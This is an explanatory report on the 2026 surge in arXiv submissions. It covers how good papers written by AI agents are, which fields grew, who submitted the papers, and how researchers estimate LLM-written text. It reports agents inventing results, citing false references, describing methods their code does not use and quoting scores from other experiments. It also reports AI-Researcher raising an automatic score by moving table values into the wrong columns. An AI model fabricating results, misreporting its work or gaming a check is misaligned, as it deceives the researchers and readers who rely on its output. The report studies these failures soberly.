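Contaldi recorded in more detail how he made his paper on arXiv's growth with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model that could run code, use a web browser and search the web. He asked his first question at 14:36 on 22 October 2026 and had a complete draft, with all its statistics and figures, about 3.75 hours later.

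In that time the model made 176 tool calls, which are requests to do things an LLM cannot do by producing text alone, such as running a program or opening a web page. A single program can send many queries, so through these calls the model sent about 1,100 queries to arXiv's database and collected some 12,000 records about individual papers. Retrieving the data took about 80 minutes because arXiv limits how quickly a program can make requests, but the model kept drafting while it waited.

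Contaldi exchanged messages with the model about 60 times, or once every four minutes. He chose the questions, reviewed the analysis and took responsibility for the result. His role was much closer to supervising a very fast assistant than to starting Denario and coming back half an hour later.

He estimated that a comparable analysis would have taken him at least a working week without the agent. If a working week is 40 hours, he reached a draft more than ten times faster. But he did not time himself doing the work both ways, and the 3.75 hours do not include work done after the draft. The paper is dated 27 October and contains a submission count from 23 October, so he must have added to it after the first afternoon. Even with another full day of revisions, he would have finished in about 12 hours instead of 40.

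## How good are the papers that AI agents write?

Papers written by AI agents range from ones with invented results to ones that solve open problems in mathematics. Their quality depends largely on the task. Most of the evidence comes from the teams that built the agents, so it depends on which papers they chose to present and whom they asked to judge them.

### What specialists thought of Denario's papers

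Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues asked specialists on their own team to score 13 of Denario's papers from 0 (really bad) to 10 (really good), with 5 for a normal paper. Three papers scored below 5 and most scored above it, with some reaching 8 or 9. These scores are probably generous, since each paper had only one scorer, a team member who knew that an AI had written it, and the team had chosen the 13 from a much larger number of runs.

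The specialists' comments are more informative than their scores. In one test, Denario analysed data on gene activity in malaria parasites and wrote four manuscripts. In all four, it used standard methods competently and reconstructed the parasite's known life cycle. It was also asked which genes might control the change from one life stage to the next, which the data may not be able to show. Denario named candidates with far more confidence than the evidence allowed. In one manuscript, it called a gene the standard marker of the parasite's male cells, though biologists have repeatedly found it active only in female ones. None of the manuscripts cited the study that produced the data, even though the prompt included the reference.

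Specialists in other fields found similar faults. In a paper on protein folding, Denario claimed excellent agreement with experiments but gave no margins of error or experimental figures. In materials science, some of the diffusion rates it calculated were off by a factor of about ten, and it failed completely on a fifth of the prompts. When it could not read some of the files from a step-counting study, it presented the failure as one of the findings.

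It did worst in pure mathematics. The team gave it an unsolved problem about the patterns of overlap that equal-sized balls can form, and none of the five papers it wrote contained a formal theorem or proof. One paper proposed a new condition that was either trivially true or trivially false, depending on the interpretation.

Some of the papers did add something. In a study of American fertility clinics, Denario examined how much a clinic's success rate varies from year to year, a question researchers had largely overlooked. The paper's statistics were basic and its references barely relevant, but the specialist found the idea interesting. In the paper on simulated galaxies, Denario examined how the mass of a galaxy's central black hole relates to the mass of its stars. It found that exploding stars influence this relation most in small galaxies, and energy released by the black holes matters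 most in large ones. As far as the team knew, nobody had shown this with that set of simulations.

One of the 13 papers was also accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that asked for papers with AI systems as their main authors and used AI systems to review them. It accepted 48 of about 250 submissions, and five of the 48, including Denario's, were entirely AI-generated. Denario used a technique from quantum physics to compress data on how clumps of dark matter merge, and estimated two properties of the universe from the result. The method worked well, but a much simpler summary of the same data did slightly better. Because AI systems reviewed the papers, the acceptance is weak evidence of what cosmologists would have thought of Denario's paper.

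### A blind test at a workshop

Clune and his co-authors gave The AI Scientist a stricter test. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The other two fell short of the threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first, but the team withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw all three whatever the outcome.

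The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent for the main conference, and the team's own researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had picked out the most promising ideas and drafts, though they did not edit the text. Three papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but one of them satisfied reviewers who had been warned to expect AI-written work.

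Denario's papers and these three came from models released in 2025 or earlier. When Clune and his co-authors ran The AI Scientist on a series of models, the newer ones wrote papers that the team's own automated reviewer scored higher. The early tests therefore probably understate what agents can do now.

### 166 papers, published without selection

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger test, in which a system wrote 166 papers about AI in 417 hours. The team gave it nine starting topics, but more than half of its papers were on topics it found itself. The run cost about $1,120 a paper, including the graphics processors for the experiments, which is 280 times the price quoted for Denario. Because the team published every paper, the results are a better guide to an agent's typical output than a few selected examples.

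Volunteers, most of them doctoral students with reviewing experience, wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They used ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, on which 6 means acceptance, but did not mark papers down for being short. The average score was 3.2. Fifty reviews gave a 6, and none gave a higher score.

Sixteen papers, or 11 per cent, averaged a 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. No reviewer gave more than a 6, so a paper with several reviewers could average 6 only if they all gave it that score. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers, only two, or 2 per cent, averaged a 6. The share of acceptable papers is probably between 2 and 11 per cent.

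The reviewers also had the code, the logs and the raw results, and had to check each paper against them. They recorded a breach of research integrity in 39 of the 140 papers, or 28 per cent. The table below counts the faults that they described in their comments, including some that they did not consider serious enough to be a breach. (An LLM sorted the comments into groups.)

| Fault | Reviews describing it | Share of all 282 reviews |
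|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | 64 | 22.7% |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 13.1% |
| Made-up methods or comparisons | 22 | 7.8% |
| Invented results | 21 | 7.4% |
| False references | 16 | 5.7% |
| Ideas falsely presented as new | 5 | 1.8% |

The last figure is the least reliable, because reviewers have to know the earlier work to recognize that someone else had the idea first. They can't find this out by comparing a paper with its own code.

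Reviewers complained about thin evidence far more often than about fabrication. They criticised the experiments in 93 per cent of reviews, most often because the experiments covered too few datasets or the results might not apply to other settings. Even the reviews that gave a 6 all included some criticism of this kind.

Reviewing began on 21 March 2026, so these papers also came from models older than those available by the autumn. The team sent a few of them to arXiv after people had checked the facts and references and disclosed that an AI had generated the papers.

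### Papers that do not match their code

The FARS reviewers judged one system. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit at Google that compared five systems, including one of the team's own. All five ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as how to move data between cloud services at the lowest cost, for a total of 75 papers.

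The team looked up every reference and reran the programs for four of the five problems to see whether they reproduced the scores in the papers. It left out the fifth problem because its scores depended on the computer used. It also had LLMs compare the method described in each paper with the code, and people checked a sample of those comparisons.

| System | False references | Scores reproduced | Method matches code |
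|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

6 per cent of the references were false, 30 per cent of the scores did not reproduce, and almost half of the papers described a different method from the one in their code.

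All the systems used the same model, so the differences come mainly from how each system used it. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory for references, and 21 per cent of DeepScientist's and 9 per cent of AI-Researcher's were false. The AI Scientist and ScientistOne took theirs from a database of real papers and had no false ones. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent never saw how the program worked, so it made up a method to go with the results. The AI Scientist sometimes took its headline score from a different experiment. In one paper it reported 25.39, but the program it submitted had scored 22.79.

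ScientistOne checks each claim against its source before it finishes a paper, but it still missed one false claim, that a program used an LLM to guide an evolutionary search. The program followed fixed rules and never called an LLM.

The comparison favours ScientistOne, because its makers designed the audit and had to adapt the other systems to problems they were not built for. Some failures also had innocent causes, such as the missing helper files that made several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crash in the rerun. But the audit shows that false references, at least, can be avoided with a model that was already on the market in the spring of 2026.

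People who write with AI tools produce false references too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 in papers that NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five experts reviewed each of those papers without catching the false references.

### 722 manuscripts from OpenAI

Agents' strongest results are in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten results that each solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

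It put them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They were not an arXiv release, so they do not explain arXiv's record count that month. (Under arXiv's new limit, a single submitter would have needed 30 years to post them all there.)

An unreleased OpenAI model produced the results. The company had given it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

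Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs and correct statements, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 17 of the 722, or 2.4 per cent. This counts only problems found in the first few days, so the true error rate could be higher.

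About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers did. A proof that passes this check is correct, but readers still have to confirm that it proves the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains how to do this and notes that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's papers.

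Some of the code does prove less than the paper it accompanies. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds about 38 for which the code does not even state the paper's main result. One of these papers offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

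Specialists have to read the argument when there is no complete Lean proof. In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that it is hard, without expert review, to establish whether research-level proofs are correct.

Even so, this is a huge improvement on the five empty mathematics papers Denario produced a year earlier. Ten days after the release, seven mathematicians wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems". They also warned that a rush to put all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage.

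### False, trivial and valuable papers

A weak paper may be false, or correct but of little use. Denario's paper on ring-shaped peptides was false because it reported an invented success. Its asteroid paper was sound but close to trivial, since it mostly confirmed known findings. The paper on black holes adds knowledge if its result holds up.

The FARS reviewers recorded no breach of integrity in 101 of the 140 papers, but at most 16 of those 101 reached the acceptance mark. At least 85 papers, or 61 per cent of the total, therefore fell below the mark without a recorded breach, about twice as many as the 39 papers with one. Some of the 85 contained ordinary mistakes, but reviewers' overall ratings followed their scores for a paper's contribution more closely than their scores for its soundness or presentation.

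Agents do much better when a machine can check the result, because failed attempts can be discarded automatically. An agent can write a hundred wrong proofs, and if Lean rejects them all, nobody has to read them. Programs can also be checked automatically when their goal is measurable. ScientistOne's best programs outscored human experts on all five of the audit's problems, because the system could score each version and keep the best.

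Automatic checks miss whatever they don't measure, though. One task in the Google audit was to rearrange a table so that an LLM could process it more efficiently. AI-Researcher raised its score by moving values into the wrong columns, which ruined the table.

No program can check in the same way whether a question is worth asking, whether the data can answer it, or what the answer means. OpenAI avoided much of the first difficulty by starting from existing open problems. Denario often had to find its own question. In the step-counting study, the specialist noticed that Denario's methods and results got weaker as its questions got more original, probably because it had fewer earlier papers to follow.

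Even a correct answer to a good question may be poorly explained or cited. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations and clearer explanations in future releases. 金融界 reports that a group of mathematicians that campaigns against AI's influence on the subject objected to OpenAI's release altogether and said that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

An agent can also miss something valuable in its own work. In another paper on asteroids, about how their spins relate to their orbits, Denario drew a figure with features that researchers did not seem to have discussed before. It did not mention them in the text, and it took a specialist to spot them.

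## Which fields have grown, and who is submitting the extra papers?

Computer science supplied a little over half of the papers that arXiv gained in 2026, but mathematics has departed furthest from its earlier growth. From January to September, arXiv received about 62,000 more papers than in the same months of 2025. According to Contaldi, 28,041 of the extra papers had no computer-science category, including 13,726 in mathematics. The other 34,000 or so were in computer science.

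Most of the rise in computer science continues an earlier trend. Submissions in the field had been growing by 24 per cent a year since 2022, as research on AI expanded, and at that rate they would have risen by about 25,000. Submissions in the other fields combined had been growing by only 8 per cent a year. At that rate they would have risen by roughly 8,000, but they rose by 28,000.

### Fast growth without an excess

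Contaldi made the same comparison for each field, fitting a trend line to its submissions from January 2022 to November 2025. The table below gives each field's average excess over that line from December 2025 to September 2026.

| Field | Yearly growth, 2022–2025 | Growth, January–September 2026 | Excess over trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 43.6% | 26.5% |
| Statistics | 10.0% | 38.3% | 26.1% |
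| Quantum physics | 12.3% | 33.6% | 17.7% |
| Condensed matter | 5.7% | 17.1% | 12.3% |
| Astrophysics | 7.5% | 14.3% | 8.8% |
| Computer science | 24.2% | 33.0% | 5.5% |
| cs.AI | 46.6% | 42.7% | −4.9% |
| Quantitative biology | 13.9% | −3.4% | −12.0% |

The counts in all but the two computer-science rows exclude papers that also have a computer-science category. Authors often cross-list machine-learning papers in statistics, and including these would inflate the figures for other fields.

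cs.AI grew almost as fast as mathematics in 2026, yet mathematics has the largest excess in the table and cs.AI has none. The difference lies in what came before. cs.AI had been growing by 47 per cent a year, so another 43 per cent left it slightly below its own line, by an amount small enough to be chance. Mathematics had been growing by 7 per cent a year, and 44 per cent took it far above.

An excess over trend is therefore only as reliable as the trend line. Submissions in cs.CL, the category for language processing, grew by 19 per cent in 2026 but fell 21 per cent short of trend, because the trend line was based on growth of 44 per cent a year and growth had probably been slowing since early 2024. The opposite happened in experimental particle physics, where submissions were 15 per cent above a noisy, almost flat trend line even though yearly growth slowed from 14 per cent in 2025 to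 11 per cent in 2026. Theoretical particle physics had a similar excess, but its growth rose from 4 to 22 per cent over the same period.

The result for cs.AI also depends on how one counts its papers. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's submission limit, writes that submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold in two years, but Contaldi's figures imply that they only doubled. (Gault (2026), on the news site 404 Media, applies the sixfold rise to all of computer science, which grew by about 65 per cent by Contaldi's figures.) The most likely explanation is that the sixfold figure covers only papers with cs.AI as their main category, whereas Contaldi also counts cross-lists. If so, a count by main category might well show an excess in cs.AI where Contaldi found none, since a sixfold rise in two years is about 145 per cent a year.

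The figure for mathematics has a different weakness, as it averages ten very different months. Year-on-year growth was still near 15 per cent in February 2026, but reached 32 per cent in May, 46 per cent in June and July, 79 per cent in August and 108 per cent in September. By then mathematics accounted for 62 per cent of the yearly increase outside computer science.

Submissions rose across all of mathematics. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of papers grew by a factor of 2.9 in differential geometry, about 2.4 in number theory and several branches of analysis, 2.3 in combinatorics and 2.0 in algebraic geometry. Among the large subfields, numerical analysis and optimisation, which depend most on computation, grew least, by a factor of 1.6. A new topic or a large conference would have produced a much more uneven increase.

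### A stand-in for mathematics

Submissions rose in most fields in 2026, so comparing mathematics with its own past cannot show how much of its rise was particular to mathematics. To estimate this, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, used a method called synthetic control. It uses a combination of other fields that together closely tracked mathematics for years to estimate how many submissions mathematics would have had in 2026 if it had kept pace with them.

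They used 18 of arXiv's archives, which are its broad sections, such as astrophysics or statistics. They left out mathematical physics, because it shares so many papers with mathematics. From the logarithm of each archive's monthly count they subtracted its usual level for that calendar month. They then chose a weight w for each archive to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/T)·Σₜ (Mₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ·Xⱼₜ)² + λ·Σⱼ wⱼ²

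M is the adjusted figure for mathematics in month t, X is the same figure for archive j, and T is the 96 months from January 2018 to December 2025. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The first term measures how much the mixture differs from the mathematics figures. The second grows when a few archives have most of the weight, which discourages mixtures that match past data by chance. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty, and Nee and co-authors chose the value that best predicted months they had held back.

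The resulting mixture is mostly physics. Astrophysics has a weight of 13 per cent, condensed matter 11 per cent and theoretical high-energy physics 10 per cent, while computer science has only 2 per cent. From 2022 to 2025 the mixture's yearly totals stayed within 2 per cent of the actual totals. For January to August 2026 it predicted 42,113 entries in the mathematics listings, including cross-lists. The actual number was 47,127, which is 11.9 per cent higher.

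To see whether a gap of that size could arise by chance, Nee and colleagues ran two kinds of placebo test. They repeated the exercise for the other archives, as if each had been the one with the surge, and calculated the ratio of the 2026 gap to the mixture's usual error. Mathematics had the largest ratio of the 15 archives that remained after the researchers dropped four that no mixture could match. If mathematics were no different from the rest, it would come first one time in 15, or 6.7 per cent of the time. That is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence, though 6.7 per cent is the lowest figure a test with 15 archives can give.

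They also repeated the test as if the surge had begun in an earlier year. The gaps were 1.1 per cent for 2023, 1.9 per cent for 2024 and −6.6 per cent for 2025, all smaller than the 11.9 per cent gap for 2026. But the 2025 result shows that the method can be wrong by more than half the 2026 gap in a year when nothing unusual was happening.

Other choices of archives and starting years gave gaps between 9.6 and 14.9 per cent, counting only mixtures that closely tracked mathematics before 2026. Three mixtures without any physics did not track it closely, and they gave gaps of −3.4, −0.7 and 11.3 per cent. Excluding them is reasonable, since a mixture that didn't match earlier years is a poor guide to 2026, but it means the finding depends on using physics for comparison.

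Contaldi's 26.5 per cent is more than twice as large mainly because he compared mathematics with its own earlier growth, while Nee and colleagues compared it with a mixture of fields that were also rising. A rough calculation reconciles the two figures. Applying the mixture's weights to Contaldi's excesses for the same fields puts the mixture about 12 per cent above its own trend. Mathematics was at 126.5 per cent of its trend, and dividing that by the mixture's 112 per cent puts mathematics about 13 per cent ahead. The periods also differ, since Nee and colleagues stopped in August and so missed the month in which mathematics doubled.

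The smaller number therefore excludes the effect of whatever raised both mathematics and physics. In their data, mathematics was 36.8 per cent above its own 2018 to 2022 trend. Starting the trend in 2020, when the pandemic had begun to distort it, raises that figure to 62.1 per cent. The comparison with other fields depends much less on the starting year.

### More authors, or the same authors more often?

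For mathematics, Contaldi also collected the author lists of every paper from September 2025 and September 2026, again leaving out those with a computer-science category. The number of papers rose from 3,945 to 8,203. It can rise in three ways: more people write papers, each person writes more of them, or fewer people share each one. In symbols,

P = A · n / a

where P is the number of papers, A the number of distinct authors, n the average number of papers per author and a the average number of authors per paper.

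| | September 2025 | September 2026 | Multiplies papers by | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 1.64 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 1.11 | 15% |

The three factors multiply to 2.08, the overall increase. Contaldi turned them into shares by taking logarithms, which convert multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 1.64 is 67 per cent of the logarithm of 2.08.

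A single month of data cannot show whether two-thirds of the growth came from new people. Most mathematicians post only a few papers a year, so most of them post nothing in any given September. Suppose 12,000 mathematicians each post one solo paper a year, at random times. About 1,000 names appear in a typical month. If they all start posting two a year, about 1,900 different names appear, and the calculation attributes 94 per cent of the growth to "more authors" even though nobody has joined.

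A longer window reduces this problem. Nee and colleagues counted authors from January to August in every paper with a mathematics category. Papers rose by 33.6 per cent, from 31,613 to 42,236 in 2026, and authors by 17.2 per cent, from 50,302 to 58,930. By Contaldi's method, the larger number of authors explains about 55 per cent of the growth, and the rest comes from more papers per author and smaller teams. The two windows cover different months, so the shares are not strictly comparable, but we would expect a lower share over the longer window if some of September's additional authors were regulars posting more often.

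Nearly all of the growth in computer science papers from 2010 to 2025 came from an increase in the number of authors. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this by dividing credit for each paper equally among its co-authors, so that the number of papers equals the number of authors times their average output. In the categories related to AI, the increase in authors explained 102.7 per cent of the growth, because average output fell slightly.

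Li and colleagues found that authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output, but newcomers wrote less than average and pulled the average back down. The gains were uneven, and gaps widened even among authors who had started with similar records. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found that papers per active arXiv author had grown smoothly, without a jump since late 2022, and the same influx of newcomers may explain this.

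Most people who were new to arXiv's computer-science section had already published elsewhere, so a new name on arXiv often belongs to an experienced researcher. But the data end in 2025, so they do not show whether this was also true of people who arrived during the surge.

### Papers with one author

The clearest change in authorship is that more papers have a single author. In mathematics, the single-author share was steady at about 29 per cent for almost four years, then began to rise around September 2025, some six months before the total number of mathematics papers began to rise sharply. The table below uses Contaldi's figures and shows growth in January to September 2026 over the same months of 2025.

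| Field | Single-author share, 2022–2025 | Single-author share, September 2026 | Growth in single-author papers | Growth in other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28.8% | 37.7% | 70% | 33% |
| Condensed matter | 7.6% | 11.8% | 71% | 13% |
| Quantitative biology | 11.7% | 16.9% | 44% | −9% |
| Experimental particle physics | 23.6% | 19.9% | 28% | 6% |

Single-author papers made up 28.5 per cent of mathematics papers in 2025 but 46 per cent of the field's increase in 2026. In condensed matter, they made up 7 per cent of papers in 2025 and 29 per cent of the increase.

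Quantitative biology is the only field in Contaldi's comparison whose output shrank in 2026. The decline was entirely in papers with several authors, and Contaldi did not look into why those fell. Single-author papers rose by 44 per cent, after rising by 5 per cent the year before. The field is small, with 249 papers in September 2026, so its percentages are less certain than those for mathematics.

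He included experimental particle physics as a control, because its submissions show no break in 2025 or 2026. Papers in this field report measurements by collaborations. Its single-author papers grew by 28 per cent in 2026 after falling by 11 per cent in 2025. Over the two years, single-author papers grew by 13 per cent and other papers by 30 per cent, so the field shows no move towards working alone.

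The trend holds for arXiv as a whole. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, found that the single-author share fell every year from 20.6 per cent in 2015 to 10.9 per cent in 2024, in line with a long shift towards team research. It edged up to 11.2 per cent in 2025 and then rose quickly:

| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| April–June | 10.5% | 14.1% |
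| July–September | 11.1% | 17.0% |

The share of single-author papers rose within all eight of arXiv's subject areas, so a boom in mathematics, where researchers work alone more often than in most sciences, can't by itself explain the overall rise. Alsudais also compared copies of arXiv's records from five different years and ruled out another explanation, that authors post papers alone and add their colleagues later.

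Single-author papers also help to show who is submitting. Contaldi's data include each paper's authors but not the account that submitted it, and someone listed on ten papers may have uploaded none of them. The only author of a paper is almost certainly its submitter too, since arXiv expects authors to upload their own work. The growth in single-author papers is therefore fairly direct evidence that more papers are coming from people acting on their own.

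It is much less clear who those people are. They could be established researchers who no longer need a student or co-author for part of the work, or newcomers with no colleagues to ask. arXiv's records do not give career stage and rarely give an employer. Of the 42,236 mathematics papers that Nee and colleagues examined for 2026, 702 stated an affiliation, and four described an author as independent or unaffiliated.

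### A few people or many?

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed the extra papers on "a relatively small proportion of authors" in a statement to Gault. He said they submit many low-quality papers and take up far more than their share of moderators' time. Boboris likewise wrote that open repositories were seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author per month.

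arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, had described the problem differently a year earlier, in a conversation with Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientific work. Ginsparg said the surge came primarily from new submitters, who had learned in minutes how to produce something that looks like a research paper, and not from long-time contributors who had lowered their standards. His concern had started with a graph of arXiv's rejection rate, which had climbed steeply since 2023.

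Nee and colleagues found a third pattern in mathematics, where more authors are posting many papers. The number with at least five papers between January and August rose by 82 per cent, from 1,234 in 2025 to 2,241 in 2026. The number with at least ten rose from 107 to 289, and the most papers by any one author rose from 20 to 44. The total number of authors also grew, but the share with at least five papers rose from 2.45 to 3.80 per cent.

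The number of these prolific authors with no mathematics papers in the same months of the previous two years nearly tripled, from 90 to 267. But the number with at least three earlier papers rose from 916 to 1,545, which accounts for 62 per cent of the additional prolific authors. The method matches people by name, so the papers of two mathematicians called Wei Wang count as one person's, and someone who adds a middle initial counts as a newcomer. These errors also existed in 2025, so they are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

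Prolific authors still account for a minority of the growth. In Contaldi's data for mathematics, submissions with at least one author who appeared on three or more papers that month rose from about 310 in September 2025 (7.8 per cent of the total) to 1,930 a year later (23.5 per cent). That increase makes up 38 per cent of all the additional papers.

Contaldi thinks even the 23.5 per cent figure is too high, partly because a larger sample contains more people with the same name. When he drew random samples from 2026 that were the same size as the 2025 sample, the figure was 10.8 per cent. This correction probably goes too far, because randomly dropping half of the papers also drops about half of each prolific author's papers, so someone with four will often fall below three. The true figure should lie between 10.8 and 23.5 per cent.

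Dietterich may still be right about the moderators' workload. The studies by Contaldi and by Nee and colleagues cover papers that arXiv accepted, while Dietterich was talking about everything that moderators have to read. A small group could take up a lot of moderators' time and add almost nothing to the record counts if most of its papers were rejected. For example, 100 people who each sent 20 papers in a month and had 19 rejected would give moderators 2,000 papers to read but add only 100 to arXiv, where they would look like ordinary authors with one paper each.

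Ginsparg's account fits with this, since a new submitter can also be prolific. It fits less well with the accepted mathematics papers of 2026, where most of the additional prolific authors came from among regular authors. But he was speaking about a rise in rejections, and in October 2025, before growth in mathematics took off. Newcomers may well have driven the rejections of 2025, and experienced mathematicians may well have driven much of the growth in accepted papers a year later.

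The accounts do conflict if one reads Dietterich's or Boboris's statement as explaining the record totals. In mathematics, the accepted papers suggest a broad rise among people who submitted one or two papers in a month, alongside a smaller but fast-growing group who submitted many. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for computer science in 2026, and the pattern there could be different. arXiv's public records don't include rejected papers or their submitters' names, so outsiders cannot check the proportion that Dietterich called small.

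## How many arXiv papers are written with AI, and do their authors write more?

By mid-2026, probably more than half of new computer-science papers on arXiv contained text that an LLM had written or heavily edited. The share was lower in mathematics but rising fast. Estimates for the same field can differ by a factor of five or more because they measure different things. Authors who use LLMs seem to write more papers, though the gain is probably smaller than the best-known study reported.

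### Four kinds of AI-written paper

People use "AI-written" for four kinds of paper. In the first, a researcher writes the paper and asks an LLM to correct the English. In the second, she gives the LLM her notes and results, and it drafts the text. In the third, the LLM writes the code, analyses the data or finds a proof, but she writes every sentence herself. In the fourth, an agent such as Denario does the whole job.

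| Measure | Edited by an LLM | Drafted by an LLM | Analysed by an LLM | Produced by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | Yes | Yes | No | Looks like drafting |
| AI-text detectors | If the editing is heavy | Usually | No | Looks like drafting |
| Authors' statements | If they report it | If they report it | If they report it | If they report it |

*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) points out that methods that examine a paper's text can't show whether AI helped with coding, data analysis or brainstorming. A mathematician who gets a proof from an LLM and writes it up in her own words will look as if she had no help. Nee and colleagues therefore treat AI's influence on language separately from its contribution to the research, and look for that contribution in what authors report.

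Detection tools cannot distinguish a fully generated text from one with corrected grammar, Andrew Gray of University College London warns in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on AI use in biomedicine. Journals therefore struggle to use these tools to filter out poor AI-generated papers.

### Estimating a share from word counts

LLMs overuse certain words, such as "delve", "pivotal" and "underscore". Researchers can use the frequency of these words across thousands of papers to estimate how many an LLM helped to write, but they can't tell from one such word whether an LLM helped with a particular paper.

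Suppose a word appears in a share h of human texts and a share a of LLM texts. If LLMs had a hand in a share s of all papers, the word will appear in a share f of them, where

f = (1 − s)·h + s·a

Solving for s gives

s = (f − h) / (a − h)

For example, suppose h is 0.1 per cent, a is 1.0 per cent, and the word appears in 0.28 per cent of new papers. Then s is 0.18 divided by 0.9, or 20 per cent. Among 100,000 papers, the word would appear in 80 of the 80,000 human papers and 200 of the 20,000 LLM papers, which adds up to the observed 280.

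The observed share f is easy to count, but a and h are not. To estimate a, researchers can have an LLM rewrite old abstracts, but the result depends on the model and the prompt. If a were 0.5 per cent in the example, the LLM share would be 45 per cent instead of 20. The early estimates of the LLM share are now out of date. Two studies of the same computer-science abstracts on arXiv, from early 2024, arrived at 35 and 18 per cent. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025), whose data ran to September 2024, estimated up to 22 per cent for computer science and up to 9 per cent for mathematics.

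Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, set a, the share of LLM texts containing a given word, to 1 instead of estimating it. Since a cannot exceed 1, this gives the lowest LLM share consistent with the data. Based on how often the word "these" appeared in biomedical abstracts from 2018 to 2022, they expected it in 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, but found it in 50 per cent. The LLM share was therefore at least 0.17 divided by 0.67, or 25 per cent.

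They then counted papers containing at least one of a large set of words. Nearly every LLM-edited text contains one of these words, so the lower bound becomes a fair estimate of the share that are LLM-edited. That estimate was 31 per cent for 2024 abstracts, compared with a minimum of 13.5 per cent from the team's older method. For full papers, it was 77 per cent in 2025 and 89 per cent in December of that year.

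These are mostly journal articles in biomedicine, so the figures do not apply to arXiv. A paper also counts if an LLM was used on any part of it. In random 255-word extracts from December 2025, the share was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods.

### What would astronomers have written without LLMs?

The human rate h can't be observed after ChatGPT's release, because nobody knows which later papers are purely human. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tested how much this matters. They counted 38 telltale words in the full text of 207,111 astronomy papers on arXiv. They took the human rate from papers from before 2020 and the assisted rate from 392 papers whose authors disclosed LLM use.

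They extended the human rate past 2020 in three ways. The resulting estimates of the share of 2025 papers written with LLM assistance ranged from 54 per cent, give or take 8 points, to about 80 per cent. When they varied other assumptions as well, the estimate fell as low as 36 per cent. Assumptions about h therefore affect the estimate far more than sampling error does.

telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, a blog post by a journal editor, objects that language was changing long before LLMs, and asks for a comparison between two earlier periods, such as 2006–2010 and 2011–2015. Saad and Ting's model does let the human rate drift. They also tracked ten neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which stayed almost flat while the telltale words became 2.6 times as common. But "galaxy" is much less subject to fashion than "robust" or "crucial", so the comparison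 would still be worth making.

The excess of telltale words in AI-assisted papers also more than halved between 2023 and 2026, as authors learned to avoid them. Saad and Ting could allow for this decline because they measured it in papers that disclosed AI use. A method that assumes a fixed excess would underestimate AI use as authors got better at disguising it.

### Judging one paper at a time

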